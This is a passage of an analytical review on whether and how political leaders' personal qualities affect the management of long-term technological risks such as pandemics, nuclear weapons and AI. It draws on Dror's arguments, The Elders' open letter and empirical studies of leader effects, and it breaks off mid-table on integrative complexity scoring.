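# Personal qualities of political leaders that matter for managing long-horizon technological risk

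## Why technological threats raise the question of leaders' character

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence can do their worst damage years after the decisions that cause or prevent it. A long-horizon technological risk is a possible serious harm from a technology that would occur mostly after the deciding leader's term, with uncertain timing and probability. Presidents and prime ministers raise or lower such risks when they fund defences, sign or refuse treaties, and regulate laboratories and companies. Political scientists, psychologists and former heads of government have therefore asked whether some people are better suited than others to managing these risks, and which personal qualities make the difference.

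### What such a threat asks of a leader

On 1 November 2005, US President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency funding to prepare for an influenza pandemic that had not yet begun. A bird flu virus, H5N1, had infected a little over 120 people in Southeast Asia since late 2003 and killed more than 60. Most of the sick had handled infected birds, and the virus did not pass easily between people. In *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, Bush (2005) proposed spending $2.8 billion on growing vaccines in cell cultures instead of chicken eggs, $1.2 billion on vaccine for 20 million people and $1 billion on antiviral drugs. Natural influenza is not a technology, but much of what protects against it would also protect against an engineered virus, as Bush pointed out. The decision also has most of the features that make harder, technological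 cases difficult to manage.

The first of these is delay. In 2005, with a little over three years left in office, George W. Bush read a history of the 1918 influenza and wanted a national strategy. Fran Townsend, then his homeland security adviser, described the start of the project in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, an ABC News report from April 2020. She was busy with counterterrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, and doubted the idea. She recalled him answering, "It may not happen on our watch, but the nation needs the plan." COVID-19 arrived two presidents later. Townsend was speaking during that pandemic, about fifteen years after the conversation, so the exact words deserve some caution.

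Nobody could give Bush a firm probability of a pandemic either. He told the audience that scientists could not say where or when the next one would strike or how severe it would be. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, a study from the same year, used the three influenza pandemics of the previous century to set a base case of one every 33 years, and also tested a wide range of other values. A 2021 paper that Hossain (2026) cites in *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* estimated the chance of a different event, a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, at about 2% a year. *Global health 2050* describes how risk modellers have also simulated tens of thousands of possible pandemics from historical and biological data. On the one-in-33 figure, the chance of at least one pandemic in the three years Bush had left was 1 − (32/33)³, or about 9%. A president who believed that estimate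 could expect, at odds of roughly ten to one, to leave office before the spending had any visible benefit.

A leader in this position also depends on specialists' knowledge. Bush could not personally check whether cell-culture vaccines would work or how close H5N1 was to spreading between people. He had to decide which specialists to believe and how much to commit in response to a warning that they themselves hedged.

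Managing these threats also depends on other governments. Early warning of an influenza pandemic relies on countries that may prefer to hide an outbreak. The partnership that Bush had announced at the United Nations that September required members to share information and virus samples at once, and 88 countries had joined by November. Cooperation is much harder when states are competing over weapons or a profitable new technology, because a government that holds back cannot be sure that others will. In *Preventing Hell on Earth*, the political scientist Yehezkel Dror (2015) expected some states to sign a global agreement and then secretly develop mass-killing weapons or dangerous high-value technologies.

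A leader who completely prevents a crisis may get no credit for it. Hossain reports that Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, told a Berlin workshop in October 2026 that the success of prevention "is measured by the crisis that never happened". Voters can see what a stockpile costs but not the deaths it prevents. Leaders are more easily blamed. Time magazine quoted Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, calling Bush's strategy "several years too late".

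Later events showed that one decision is not enough. The administration worked on the plan intensively for three years, and cabinet officials rehearsed their responses. Later governments shelved large parts of it or left them unfinished. Tom Bossert, who worked in the Bush White House, told Good Morning America that preparedness needs a budget every year, institutions that outlast an administration, and experienced leadership, and that a transfer of power every four years can disrupt all three. In July 2026 US health agencies again asked for more money, proposing $53.3 billion over three years for health emergencies, against about $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

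### Dror's argument

Dror (1928–2026) gave the fullest statement of the view that such threats call for a better kind of leader. Born in Vienna, Dror taught political science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and helped to found the policy sciences, the study of how governments make decisions and how they could make them better. The Jewish People Policy Institute's *Founders* page also lists service on the senior staff of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and as senior adviser in the offices of Israeli prime ministers and defence ministers. The argument runs through several works, and it comes down to four premises:

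1. Political leaders take the decisive choices about dangerous technologies.
2. Making those choices well requires certain moral, cognitive and volitional qualities.
3. Most leaders lack these qualities.
4. Deliberate effort can reduce the lack.

Dror concludes that improving political leaders should be a top priority.

In *Priming Political Leaders for Fateful Choices*, Dror supports the first premise mainly by pointing to political leaders' authority. He argues that only they can legitimately make laws and issue binding directives, control large-scale force in well-ordered states, and set up global institutions. Scientists and entrepreneurs also shape the future, but within limits that political leaders set. In 2005, for example, government researchers had already developed an H5N1 vaccine, but it took the president and Congress to buy enough for 20 million people. This shows that the office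 matters, but not that the person holding it does, since another president with the same advisers and bird flu reports might have made the same request to Congress.

The second premise concerns three kinds of quality. Cognitive qualities determine how a leader forms and revises beliefs, such as whether a president takes a pandemic seriously when the evidence is a few dozen deaths abroad, and drops the worry if the evidence changes. Moral qualities determine which means a leader will use and whose interests the leader counts, including whether those interests extend to people who will fall ill under a later government. Volitional qualities, or qualities of will, determine whether a leader acts on a judgment when that requires sacrifice and keeps to it, for instance by defending the stockpile in the fourth budget as firmly as in the first.

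Dror supports this premise partly with historical evidence, which is weak. *Humanity-Craft for New Epoch Leaders*, Marien's review of Dror's 2014 book, lists the 22 figures that Dror profiled as prototypes. They include Nelson Mandela, Winston Churchill and Jean Monnet, but also Adolf Hitler and Osama bin Laden. Dror found that they shared twelve attributes, including devotion to a mission, unconventional thinking, self-confidence and an iron will. These attributes may describe people who change history, but because they fit both Mandela and Hitler, they cannot be used to predict who will change it for the better. That is a good reason to keep moral qualities separate from strength of will. Dror also chose people who had already influenced history, so the profiles cannot show how many leaders had the same attributes and achieved nothing.

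The third premise is the boldest. Asked whether the vast majority of present leaders can cope with fateful choices, Dror answers "in the main, no!" Dror considers scientific literacy a minimum requirement and reports a "strong impression", from contacts with senior politicians in many countries, that few of them meet it. The publisher of *Avant-Garde Politician* also advertises Dror's experience in the "hot corridors" of power. Few academics have had such access, and an adviser sees things that no survey could. But advisers may be prone to think that leaders need more advice, and readers cannot check Dror's impression because Dror gives no count of the politicians, no common test and no comparison with other educated people.

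On the fourth premise, *Priming Political Leaders* answers with a loud "yes" that leaders can be improved. Its remedies include changes to elections and what Dror calls priming, which means confronting leaders with the tasks ahead and the qualities they need. But in *Preventing Hell on Earth*, Dror admits that these concrete proposals are inadequate and has found even less in the work of others.

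Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that effort spent on improving leaders does more good than the same effort spent on changing the institutions around them. Dror gives the best reason to doubt this. Dror writes that leaders who divert resources to the future of humanity risk losing the next election, and that unsuitable institutions and a "sleep-walking" public bear much of the blame for politicians' failures. If so, a leader with every quality on the list might lose office sooner.

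### The call for long-view leadership

A much more public version of the same complaint appeared on 15 February 2024. The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded, published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies. It covers climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. Long-view leadership, in the definition that The Elders (2024) and their co-signatories gave, joins three things: the determination to resolve intractable problems instead of merely managing them, the wisdom to decide on scientific evidence and reason, and the humility to listen to all those affected. Leaders also need the moral strength to deal with present concerns and long-term risks together, often against vested interests. Five principles follow:

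- thinking beyond short-term political cycles
- compromise and collaboration between countries
- compassion for all people
- respect for international law, with transparency and accountability
- a hopeful vision of a shared future

More than 150 prominent people from nearly 60 countries signed the call for long-view leadership, according to The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* They included Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Ban Ki-moon, former UN secretary-general; the former prime ministers Gordon Brown and Julia Gillard; the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the astronomer Martin Rees; and the musicians Annie Lennox and Peter Gabriel. The Elders have since pressed the case on AI in particular. *Mandela's Legacy in Action* (Austin, 2026) reports that on 27 March 2026 they and a group of scientists and human rights advocates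 urged governments to regulate AI for the public good before it leads to disaster.

Dror and the signatories want leaders to have much the same virtues. Wisdom is cognitive, determination is a matter of will, and humility is both cognitive (readiness to learn) and moral (whose voice counts). They differ over what is missing. The signatories hold that the knowledge and resources already exist and that "too many of our leaders lack the political will or capability" to use them. Dror thinks the understanding is missing as well. In his view, the dangers of AI are in dispute, the right countermeasures are far from clear, and the values for judging something like human enhancement hardly exist yet. The flu request supports each view a little. Bush could buy antiviral drugs at once, given the will and the money, but the largest item was for a way of making vaccine quickly that nobody had yet used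 on a large scale.

The signatories and Dror also disagree about how to get other countries to cooperate. The signatories rely on compromise, the rule of law and agreements that everyone can inspect. Dror considers voluntary compliance an illusion and wants a global authority, led at first by China and the United States, that can impose rules by force.

Dror and the Elders differ most sharply over the public. Dror finds it hard to imagine that large parts of humanity will understand questions that strain the best minds, so he rejects mass petitions and referenda on them for the next 10 to 80 years. In his view, leaders should weigh public opinion on its merits without being "enslaved" by it, and may even, as Marien notes, hide from the public how much of a gamble some choices are. He also wants leaders to enlighten the public and win its support, and thinks lasting success depends on this.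 The Elders and their partners put their case in a petition that anyone may sign. The Future of Life Institute's page for it, *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, shows 2,672 signatures. They addressed it to candidates in a year when half the world's adults faced elections, and they count listening as part of good leadership.

Neither side offers evidence about what the public can judge. Dror's case seems to conflate two kinds of question. Few voters could have assessed cell-culture technology in 2005, but many could have said whether they wanted the country to insure itself against a rare disaster, and at what price. A leader has less excuse for bypassing voters on the second kind of question.

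### Traits, skills, states and incentives

Both Dror and The Elders move quickly from what leaders do to what they are like. That step needs care because the same act can have at least four explanations.

| Term | Meaning | Example in a decision about pandemic funding |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | A fairly stable disposition of a person | A minister who has asked about remote dangers in every post, popular or not |
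| Skill | An ability that a person can learn | Reading an epidemic forecast together with its margin of error |
| State | A passing condition | Alarm in the weeks after an outbreak abroad |
| Incentive | A reward or penalty that the office brings | Voters who thank a government for a new hospital and never notice a stockpile |

Traits, skills, states and incentives each call for a different remedy. If the trouble is a trait, voters and parties must choose different people. A missing skill can be taught. A temporary state such as alarm fades, so a government that wants to use it has to commit the money before it passes. Incentives change when somebody changes the rules or the politics around the office. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that health officials and drug company executives at the World Health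 Summit in October 2026 urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a national security asset, and no longer as discretionary health spending. This is an attempt to change incentives, and if it works, it would influence leaders of any character.

The 2005 decision shows how hard it is to tell the four apart from outside. It might have reflected a settled concern with remote dangers, or the mood of a government that had lived through the attacks of September 2001. Bossert recalled that unlikely catastrophes no longer seemed fantastical after those attacks. Bush also had a political incentive. Time described him as eager to show how closely he had studied pandemic flu at a news conference where he was under attack over Hurricane Katrina. Staff told the magazine that he had begun the book on the 1918 influenza in July, before the hurricane, so Katrina cannot have started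 his interest, though it may have hastened the announcement. Researchers cannot settle the matter from a single decision and need to observe one person in many situations, or many people in the same situation.

### Time discounting

Much of what people mean by short-termism can be put into one formula. Time discounting is the practice of giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. In the standard version a harm of size *H* that lies *t* years away has a present weight of

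*V* = *H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the yearly discount rate. Take Bush's $7.1 billion and suppose, purely for illustration, that it would certainly avert $100 billion of losses 15 years later. At a rate of 3% those losses weigh $64 billion today, nine times the cost. At 20% they weigh about $6.5 billion, and the programme no longer looks worth its price. The two sides balance at a rate of roughly 19%.

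The programme's expected benefit is proportional to its chance of success. If the money has only a one in four chance of averting the losses, the present value of that benefit at a 3% discount rate falls to $16 billion, and the break-even rate falls to about 9%. A leader who rejects the programme may therefore be impatient, or may be patient but doubt the forecast, and the refusal alone does not show which.

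People's behaviour often departs from this smooth curve and tends to fit *H* / (1 + *kt*) better, where *k* measures impatience. This curve drops steeply over short delays and then flattens, so a person may sincerely plan to make a sacrifice next year and put it off again when next year comes. Elections can also produce a cut-off. A politician with three years left in office who cares only about getting credit before leaving gives full weight to those three years and none to the fourth. The same person may be patient with family savings, so steep discounting in office is weak evidence of an impatient character.

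### How researchers study leaders

Heads of government rarely take personality tests, so most researchers study them from a distance. One approach is to have trained readers or software score their speeches and interviews by fixed rules. Integrative complexity, for example, is a score from one to seven for how far a text distinguishes and connects several sides of an issue, regardless of its conclusion. A coder would give some credit to the passage where Bush says that there is no evidence of an imminent pandemic but still cause for vigilance. The method can be used on leaders who have died, and other researchers can repeat the scoring. Its main weakness is that speechwriters draft the words and leaders fit them to the audience, so the score may reflect the staff or the occasion rather than the leader. Using unscripted answers reduces this problem somewhat.

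Other researchers ask biographers and historians to fill in a standard personality questionnaire about a leader they have studied for years. These raters know far more about the leader than any single speech contains, but they also know how the leader's decisions turned out. Someone who rated a president's foresight in 2006 might have seen the flu plan as a distraction from more urgent business, while after 2020 the same plan looks prescient. If researchers use such ratings to explain a leader's success, the ratings already partly reflect that success.

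Researchers can give decision tasks to politicians who agree to take part. They might ask serving legislators to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, or between two imaginary policies with different delays and odds, and then ask ordinary citizens the same questions. This comes closest to measuring a quality directly, because everyone faces the same problem and nobody else writes their answers. But politicians usually lose nothing by their choices, and those who take part may differ from those who refuse. Participants are mostly legislators and local councillors, seldom the presidents and prime ministers who would have to sign the request for $7.1 billion.

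## Whether it matters who leads

Dror's first premise is that political leaders make the decisive choices. This supports the case for better leaders only if there is a leader effect, meaning that some part of the outcome would have been different if someone else had held the office.

### The case that individuals hardly count

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, trace the sceptical view back to Leo Tolstoy, who saw famous leaders as labels that people attach afterwards to events beyond anyone's control. Karl Marx allowed leaders some choice, but only among options that history had already fixed. The modern version is less sweeping and harder to dismiss. Candidates must move towards the voters in the middle to win, parties hold them to a programme, and courts, legislatures and coalition partners can block what they dislike. On this view, whoever takes office will do roughly what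 their predecessor did.

Thomas Carlyle held the opposite view, that great individuals make history. The sociologist Max Weber took a position between the two, that a leader's personality could matter a great deal, but only where bureaucracy and custom did not constrain the leader. Researchers can test Weber's view because it implies that leaders have large effects where institutions are weak and small effects where institutions are strong.

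Comparing results under different leaders is not enough to show whether leaders matter. The US economy grew by more than 6% a year in Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other postwar president, but Truman may have been lucky. Voters also tend to re-elect presidents in booms, and coups are rarer when the economy is doing well, so a leader with a good record may have stayed in office for a long time because the economy grew.

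### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office, because the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash is close to random with respect to the economy. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office, and studied 57 of those deaths. They left out 28 assassinations, because the unrest behind a killing may also affect growth, and some deaths for which they had too little data or which came too soon after another.

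For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after, omitting the year of the death. They looked for unusually large changes in either direction. They did not expect growth to rise or fall overall, since the dead leader might have been better or worse than the successor, and the average change was almost exactly zero.

The size of the swings gives an estimate of how much leaders differ. If growth varies from year to year with variance σ², the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5 by chance alone. Suppose that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds θ to yearly growth, and that a successor's quality has nothing to do with the predecessor's. A change of leader then adds 2θ² to that variance. Around the 57 deaths, the variance was 31% higher than chance would produce, so

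2θ² = 0.31 × 2σ²/5

Jones and Olken studied how countries' economic growth changed after leaders died in office. If the standard deviation of annual growth is 6 percentage points, their results imply that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a lot for one person. They also repeated the test as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, and the unusual swings in growth disappeared, as they should if the deaths were the cause.

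The effect came from autocracies, where a leader one standard deviation above average raised annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was stronger where no legislature or political party could check them. This fits Weber well. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars and civil wars after a leader's death and found nothing unusual, though they could easily have missed an effect because wars are rare. Their results on growth therefore don't show that leaders matter for weapons and security.

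### Leadership or chance

Fifty-seven deaths is a small sample, and a sudden death may disrupt an economy whoever takes over. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, devised a test that uses every leader, however they left office. They first measure how much of the variation in growth lines up with changes of leader. That figure alone can't show whether leaders matter. When they assigned the terms of US mayors at random, the fictitious terms still "explained" 61% of the variation in local employment, because cities have their own trends and employment tends to be similar from one year to the next.

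Researchers compare how well leaders' terms fit a country's growth record with how well they would fit by chance. They keep each leader's term whole, shuffle the order of the terms within each country, and measure the fit again. Suppose a country grew by 4%, 4% and 1% in three years, with one leader in office for the first two and another for the third. The real terms fit perfectly, because growth didn't change within either term. If the one-year term had come first, the two-year term would have covered a 4% year and a 1% year, and the fit would be worse. If real terms fit better than shuffled ones across many countries, leaders probably made a difference, though a single country isn't enough to show this.

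Berry and Fowler applied this to growth from 1876 to 2010. The real terms accounted for 27.5% of the variation and the shuffled ones for 24.4% on average, and only 3 of 1,000 shuffles beat the real order. From simulations they worked out that a gap of this size means leaders are responsible for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. A leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points a year, nearly the same as Jones and Olken's estimate from different data and a different method. The results again depend on the type of government:

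| Countries | Number | Share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real terms | Extra yearly growth under a leader one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always autocratic | 29 | 5.3% | About 2 points |
| Changed between autocracy and democracy | 89 | 0.6% | About 1.5 points |
| Always democratic | 35 | 50.6% | None detected |

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to identify which leaders had affected economic growth. Of 650 leaders who had served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect that could be distinguished from zero. Assuming that all leaders were equal gave more accurate results than judging them by average growth during their terms. The data also suggest that autocrats differ more from one another than democratic leaders do. But growth in autocracies is more erratic, so individual autocrats were no more likely to have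 a distinguishable effect, and some democratic leaders had one. Botswana's first president, Seretse Khama, had the largest positive effect. These findings are a problem for Dror's historical profiles, because if economists with sixty years of data usually cannot tell whether a leader was good for growth, a reputation for greatness is weak evidence of what a leader achieved.

The lack of a measurable effect in democracies has at least two explanations. Institutions may prevent leaders from doing much good or harm. Or, as Berry and Fowler point out, elections may produce leaders of similar quality, so that replacing one with another changes little even though leadership matters. Dror could use the second explanation to argue that if nearly all democratic leaders lack the qualities he wants, comparing them would show no effect, and a better kind of leader might still do much better. That is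 possible, but the data cannot support the claim because such a leader would be outside them.

Growth is also a hard test of whether leaders matter, because no president controls an economy. Berry and Fowler found that US governors had no detectable effect on incomes or employment but did affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans barely changed these results, so party did not explain them. Asking Congress for pandemic funds, as Bush did in 2005, is more like setting a state budget than raising national income, so individual leaders may affect it even in a democracy.

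### How close elections help

Researchers can use leaders' deaths and shuffled terms to show that leaders differ, but not to show which kind does better. For that, they need to compare places that got one type of leader with otherwise similar places that got another. Simple comparisons mislead here too, because large, rich cities elect different mayors from small, poor ones and would have had a different epidemic whoever was mayor.

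The close-election comparison, which statisticians call regression discontinuity, deals with this as follows. Take university graduates as the example.

1. Find the towns where one of the top two candidates was a graduate and the other was not.
2. Record the graduate's margin, *m*: +2 for a win by two percentage points, −2 for a loss by two.
3. Concentrate on towns where *m* is close to zero. Rain on election day or a late news story could have tipped these races, so the towns on either side should be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.
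4. Fit one line to the later death rates of towns where the graduate won and another to those where the graduate lost. The gap between the lines at *m* = 0 is the estimated effect.
5. Check that the towns did not already differ at that point before the election, and that there is no suspicious cluster of very narrow wins.

As an equation, the death rate in a town is

*y* = *α* + *βG* + *f*(*m*) + error

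where *G* is 1 if the graduate won and 0 otherwise, *f*(*m*) is the pair of fitted lines, and *β* is the gap. The estimate strictly applies only to places with close races. It also captures the effect of electing a certain person, with everything else that person brings to the job, and not the effect of the degree alone.

### Mayors in the pandemic

During COVID-19, researchers could compare thousands of local leaders facing the same virus at the same time. Brazil suited this comparison especially well because mayors could decide for themselves whether to close shops or require masks. President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed the disease as a sniffle, the federal government largely refused to impose restrictions, and the Supreme Court barred it from overruling local governments that did.

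Journalists had credited Angela Merkel's scientific training for Germany's early handling of COVID-19. *When Science Strikes Back* (Dos Passos and Cubillos, 2023) tested the idea on Brazilian mayors with a degree and work experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Most were engineers, and doctors did not count. By the end of November 2020, towns where such a candidate had narrowly won in 2016 had about 103 fewer COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people than towns where one had narrowly lost. These mayors also appeared to have imposed about two more of the five kinds of restrictions studied, mainly mask requirements and limits on public transport.

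The estimate is hard to believe at face value. The main sample has only 98 municipalities, and the estimate for deaths rests on the 35 with the closest races. Deaths in the whole sample averaged 87 per 100,000, fewer than these mayors supposedly prevented. Since no town can have fewer than zero deaths, the towns where the scientists and engineers narrowly lost would need a rate above 103, yet all the towns where they lost averaged 80. The towns where they won averaged 95, the opposite of the claimed effect, though chance could explain the difference. The result also loses statistical significance when the analysis includes only margins under three points or widens the range to about 15. These mayors may have prevented some deaths, but the sample is too small to show how many.

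There is better evidence from Italy. In *The Demographic Impact of Leadership*, Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini (2025) studied close mayoral elections between a college graduate and a non-graduate, comparing towns where the graduate won with towns where the non-graduate won. They measured excess mortality, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected, so the results didn't depend on how well each town tested for Covid-19. During the first wave, having a graduate mayor reduced the probability of any excess deaths by 22% and the excess death rate by 65%. They found no significant effect in the second wave.

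Their explanation is that early in 2020 mayors had little guidance and had to judge an unfamiliar danger for themselves. By November the national government had sorted regions into yellow, orange and red zones with set restrictions, and towns had learned from each other. If this explanation is right, a mayor's own judgment mattered most before anyone had written the rules. It is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and a significant effect in one wave and none in the other does not by itself prove that the effect differed between the waves.

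Other studies make it hard to conclude that educated or expert leaders do better in general. *Destined to Save Lives* (Nascimento, 2023) found that Brazilian towns whose mayors had worked in health care did not have significantly lower death rates or spend significantly more on health between 2005 and 2019. *The effects of educated leaders on policy and politics* (Bastos and Sanchez, 2024) found that highly educated Brazilian mayors between 2000 and 2008 spent public money differently but got no better results, and their towns did worse on economic growth and children's health.

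These two studies cover ordinary years, but Juan Pablo Chauvin and Clemence Tricaud also found no effect of education during the Brazilian epidemic, in a separate test they ran as a check on their work on women mayors. Italy's result may therefore reflect something specific to Italy, such as how early the virus arrived or what sort of graduate runs for mayor there, rather than a general benefit of education in a crisis.

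### Women mayors and the next election

Research on women mayors shows how easily the effect of an incentive can be mistaken for the effect of a personal trait. In *Under Pressure*, Bruce, Cavgias and colleagues (2021) found that Brazilian towns where a woman had narrowly beaten a man had 21.7 to 25.5 fewer COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in 2020, roughly 40% below the average in towns that elected a man. The women were more likely to require masks and ban gatherings. Differences in education and ideology did not explain the result, so the researchers thought that women and men in office probably differed in traits the data did not record.

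*Gender and Electoral Incentives* (Chauvin and Tricaud, 2024) used the same kind of comparison but tracked deaths day by day. It also found fewer deaths over the whole year in towns led by women, but those towns had about 5 more deaths per 100,000 than towns led by men in April and May, and about 10 fewer in November and December. The women closed non-essential businesses 56 days later on average than the men, then kept restrictions in place for longer in September and October. A stable trait such as greater caution or concern for health should have had an effect from the beginning.

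Chauvin and Tricaud suggest that women were responding to voters who expected less of them. In their model, a mayor who wants to be re-elected chooses restrictions of strength

*P* = ln(*λpψ*) / *λ*

where *ψ* is the size of the threat, *p* is the probability that voters give it, and *λ* is how effective they expect the mayor's measures to be. The authors assume that *λ* is lower for women. With *ψ* = 3, *λ* = 4 for a man and *λ* = 2 for a woman, voters who put the danger at 25% lead the man to choose 0.27 and the woman 0.20. At 75%, he chooses 0.55 and she chooses 0.75. When voters doubt the danger, a woman gets little credit for closing shops and does less of it. Once they are frightened, she has to do more to reassure them.

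The most telling evidence comes from Brazil's term limits. Mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, so some of those in office in 2020 could run again and others could not. The difference between women and men appeared only among those who could run again. The pattern was also stronger where the gender pay gap was larger, which Chauvin and Tricaud took as a sign of greater bias among voters. Second-term mayors also have more experience and two election wins behind them, but Chauvin and Tricaud found no sign that inexperience explained the result.

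Their account fits the timing better than a difference in character does. It also undermines a calculation by Bruce and colleagues that Brazil would have saved about 75,000 lives if women had run half its municipalities. If the effect comes from fear of losing the next election, it should be smaller where mayors hold safe seats, and most mayors did not win narrowly. Comparing countries does not support a general female advantage either, at least in speed. Aldrich and Lotito (2020), in *Pandemic Performance*, found no evidence that countries with women leaders issued stay-at-home orders, closed schools or began information campaigns at different times from others.

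### What a degree reveals about a person

Even a reliable study of graduate mayors would not show which quality had helped. A degree may indicate intelligence, persistence, a wealthy family or useful friends, and it may have taught the mayor something. Mattioli and colleagues accept this and treat education as a proxy for several characteristics. Dos Passos and Cubillos concede that intelligence might explain their results, and suggest that giving politicians research findings directly might work as well as electing scientists. That would work if graduates did better because they could read an epidemic curve, but not if they did better because they admitted mistakes sooner.

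Comparisons based on elections are also complicated because candidates are not a random sample of their group. Chauvin and Tricaud found that women who narrowly won were better educated on average than men who narrowly won. This could happen if voters hold women to a higher standard, so that only stronger women reach a close race. The reverse could apply to any background that voters like. If voters are impressed by degrees, a graduate who only just wins may have weaknesses that offset that advantage. Comparing that graduate with a non-graduate who did equally well would then understate the effect of education.

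The mayoral studies show that the choice of mayor can affect how many people die in an epidemic, which supports the first premise. They provide much weaker support for the second, that particular qualities make the difference, because none of them measured a trait directly.

### Leaders and the bomb

Two works on nuclear weapons come closer to long-horizon technological risk and to personal beliefs. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jacques Hymans (2006) argued that the decision to build a bomb depends on a leader's national identity conception, meaning how the leader sees the nation in relation to the countries that matter most to it. He calls leaders "oppositional nationalists" if they believe that the other side's interests and values are fundamentally opposed to their own nation's and that their nation is at least the other side's equal. In his account, fear makes these leaders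 want the bomb, and pride convinces them that their country can build it.

Hymans scored leaders' speeches for these attitudes and studied decisions in France, Australia, Argentina and India. Australia is a useful case because its leaders changed more than its situation did. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and later governments gave it up. The theory also helps explain why most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not, since few have had oppositional nationalists as leaders. But four countries is a small sample, and a frightening neighbour may both bring an oppositional nationalist to power and make a bomb attractive to any leader.

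In *When Leaders Matter*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz (2015) tested a simpler characteristic on many more leaders. They found that heads of government who had taken part in an armed rebellion were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after controlling for the country's security, economy and political system. Mao Zedong is one example. Former rebels may be more willing to take risks, or may value national independence more because they fought for it. Rebel experience has one advantage over speeches as evidence, because it predates the nuclear decision and speechwriters cannot change it. But rebels tend to take power in countries with violent histories and hostile neighbours, and statistical controls may not capture all of that. Neither work uses chance events, such as a leader's unexpected death or a close election, to separate the leader's effect from that of the circumstances.

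### From epidemics to slower dangers

Leader effects are unusually easy to see in an epidemic. Mayors who closed shops in March could learn within weeks whether hospitals were filling up, and researchers could count deaths before the mayors left office. With a slow technological threat, the results may appear under a later leader. Berry and Fowler's test counts a leader's influence only during that leader's term. Applied to pandemic preparedness, it would have attributed any benefit from Bush's 2005 plan to the president in office in 2020. Researchers can adjust the test for a delay of a year or two, but nobody knows what delay to use for a danger that may arrive in fifteen years or never.

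The Italian results leave open whether leaders matter more or less for long-term technological risks than they did for a virus. If leaders matter most before there are rules to follow, they should have more scope with a new weapon or an unfamiliar form of AI, which may go without settled rules for years. But a slow threat also gives parties, officials and later leaders more time to reverse a good decision or correct a bad one. Much of Bush's plan lapsed under his successors. Mayors also had more control over their problem than a head of government has over an arms race, where a rival's choices may matter as much as the leader's own.

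Public opinion may make an even greater difference. In early April 2020, 85% of Brazilians in an Ipsos survey expected life to return to normal by June. Chauvin and Tricaud treat these weeks as a period when voters thought the danger was unlikely, and in their model every mayor who wants to be re-elected does little then. Brazilian voters changed their minds within about two months, once deaths began to mount, but voters can go on thinking a technological threat is unlikely for decades. The mayors also faced voters that November, after most of the year's deaths had occurred, whereas a president who neglects a slow threat may never face voters after the harm has occurred.

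## Cognitive qualities: judgment under uncertainty

None of the studies of mayors measured a personal quality directly. The research that comes closest to doing so is mostly about how leaders think, so it is the best place to start testing Dror's claim that good choices about dangerous technologies require particular qualities.

### Four qualities that people call judgment

Suppose a laboratory asks a government to fund experiments that would make a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. The scientists want to learn which mutations to look for in the wild, and critics fear that the virus will escape. A prime minister would need at least four distinct qualities to show "good judgment" in this case. Each of the fictional prime ministers below has only one of the four.

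- Integrative complexity means seeing several sides of an issue and how they connect. The first prime minister can explain how early warning, accidents and secrecy abroad affect one another. But she settled her view years ago and reads nothing that challenges it, her predictions are usually wrong, and she thinks antibiotics kill viruses.
- Open-mindedness is readiness to seek out evidence against one's own view and give it fair weight. The second invites his harshest critics and changes his mind when they make a good point. But he considers one argument at a time, cannot tell a strong study from a weak one, and guesses badly at what will happen next.
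- Forecasting skill is the ability to give accurate probabilities. When the third says that something has a 20% chance, it happens about one time in five, because she looks up how often similar things have happened before. She does not understand the experiments, sees the decision as a matter of one number, and ignores objections once she has it.
- Scientific literacy is understanding how researchers reach their findings well enough to judge how far to trust them. The fourth notices that the laboratory's safety figures come from a very small sample. But he thinks the question has a single technical answer, dismisses anyone who disagrees, and is far too confident about how soon the results will be useful.

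Forecasting and scientific literacy are largely learnable skills, while open-mindedness is closer to a trait. Integrative complexity is partly a trait and partly a temporary state, which makes the research on it harder to interpret.

### Scoring complexity

Integrative complexity has by far the longest record of research on real leaders. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes how paragraphs are scored from 1 to 7 for differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate viewpoint or aspect of a question, and integration means connecting them, for example by describing a trade-off. A paragraph with neither scores 1, one with differentiation alone scores 3, and one with both scores 5. A score of 7 requires a general principle that explains how the connections work and where they stop applying. Coders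 give 2, 4 or 6 when a paragraph implies the next level without stating it.

Three invented statements about the bird flu experiments would score roughly as follows:

| Statement | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "These experiments are absolutely reckless. Everyone who understands them agrees that we must stop them." | 1 | One consideration and no legitimate disagreement |
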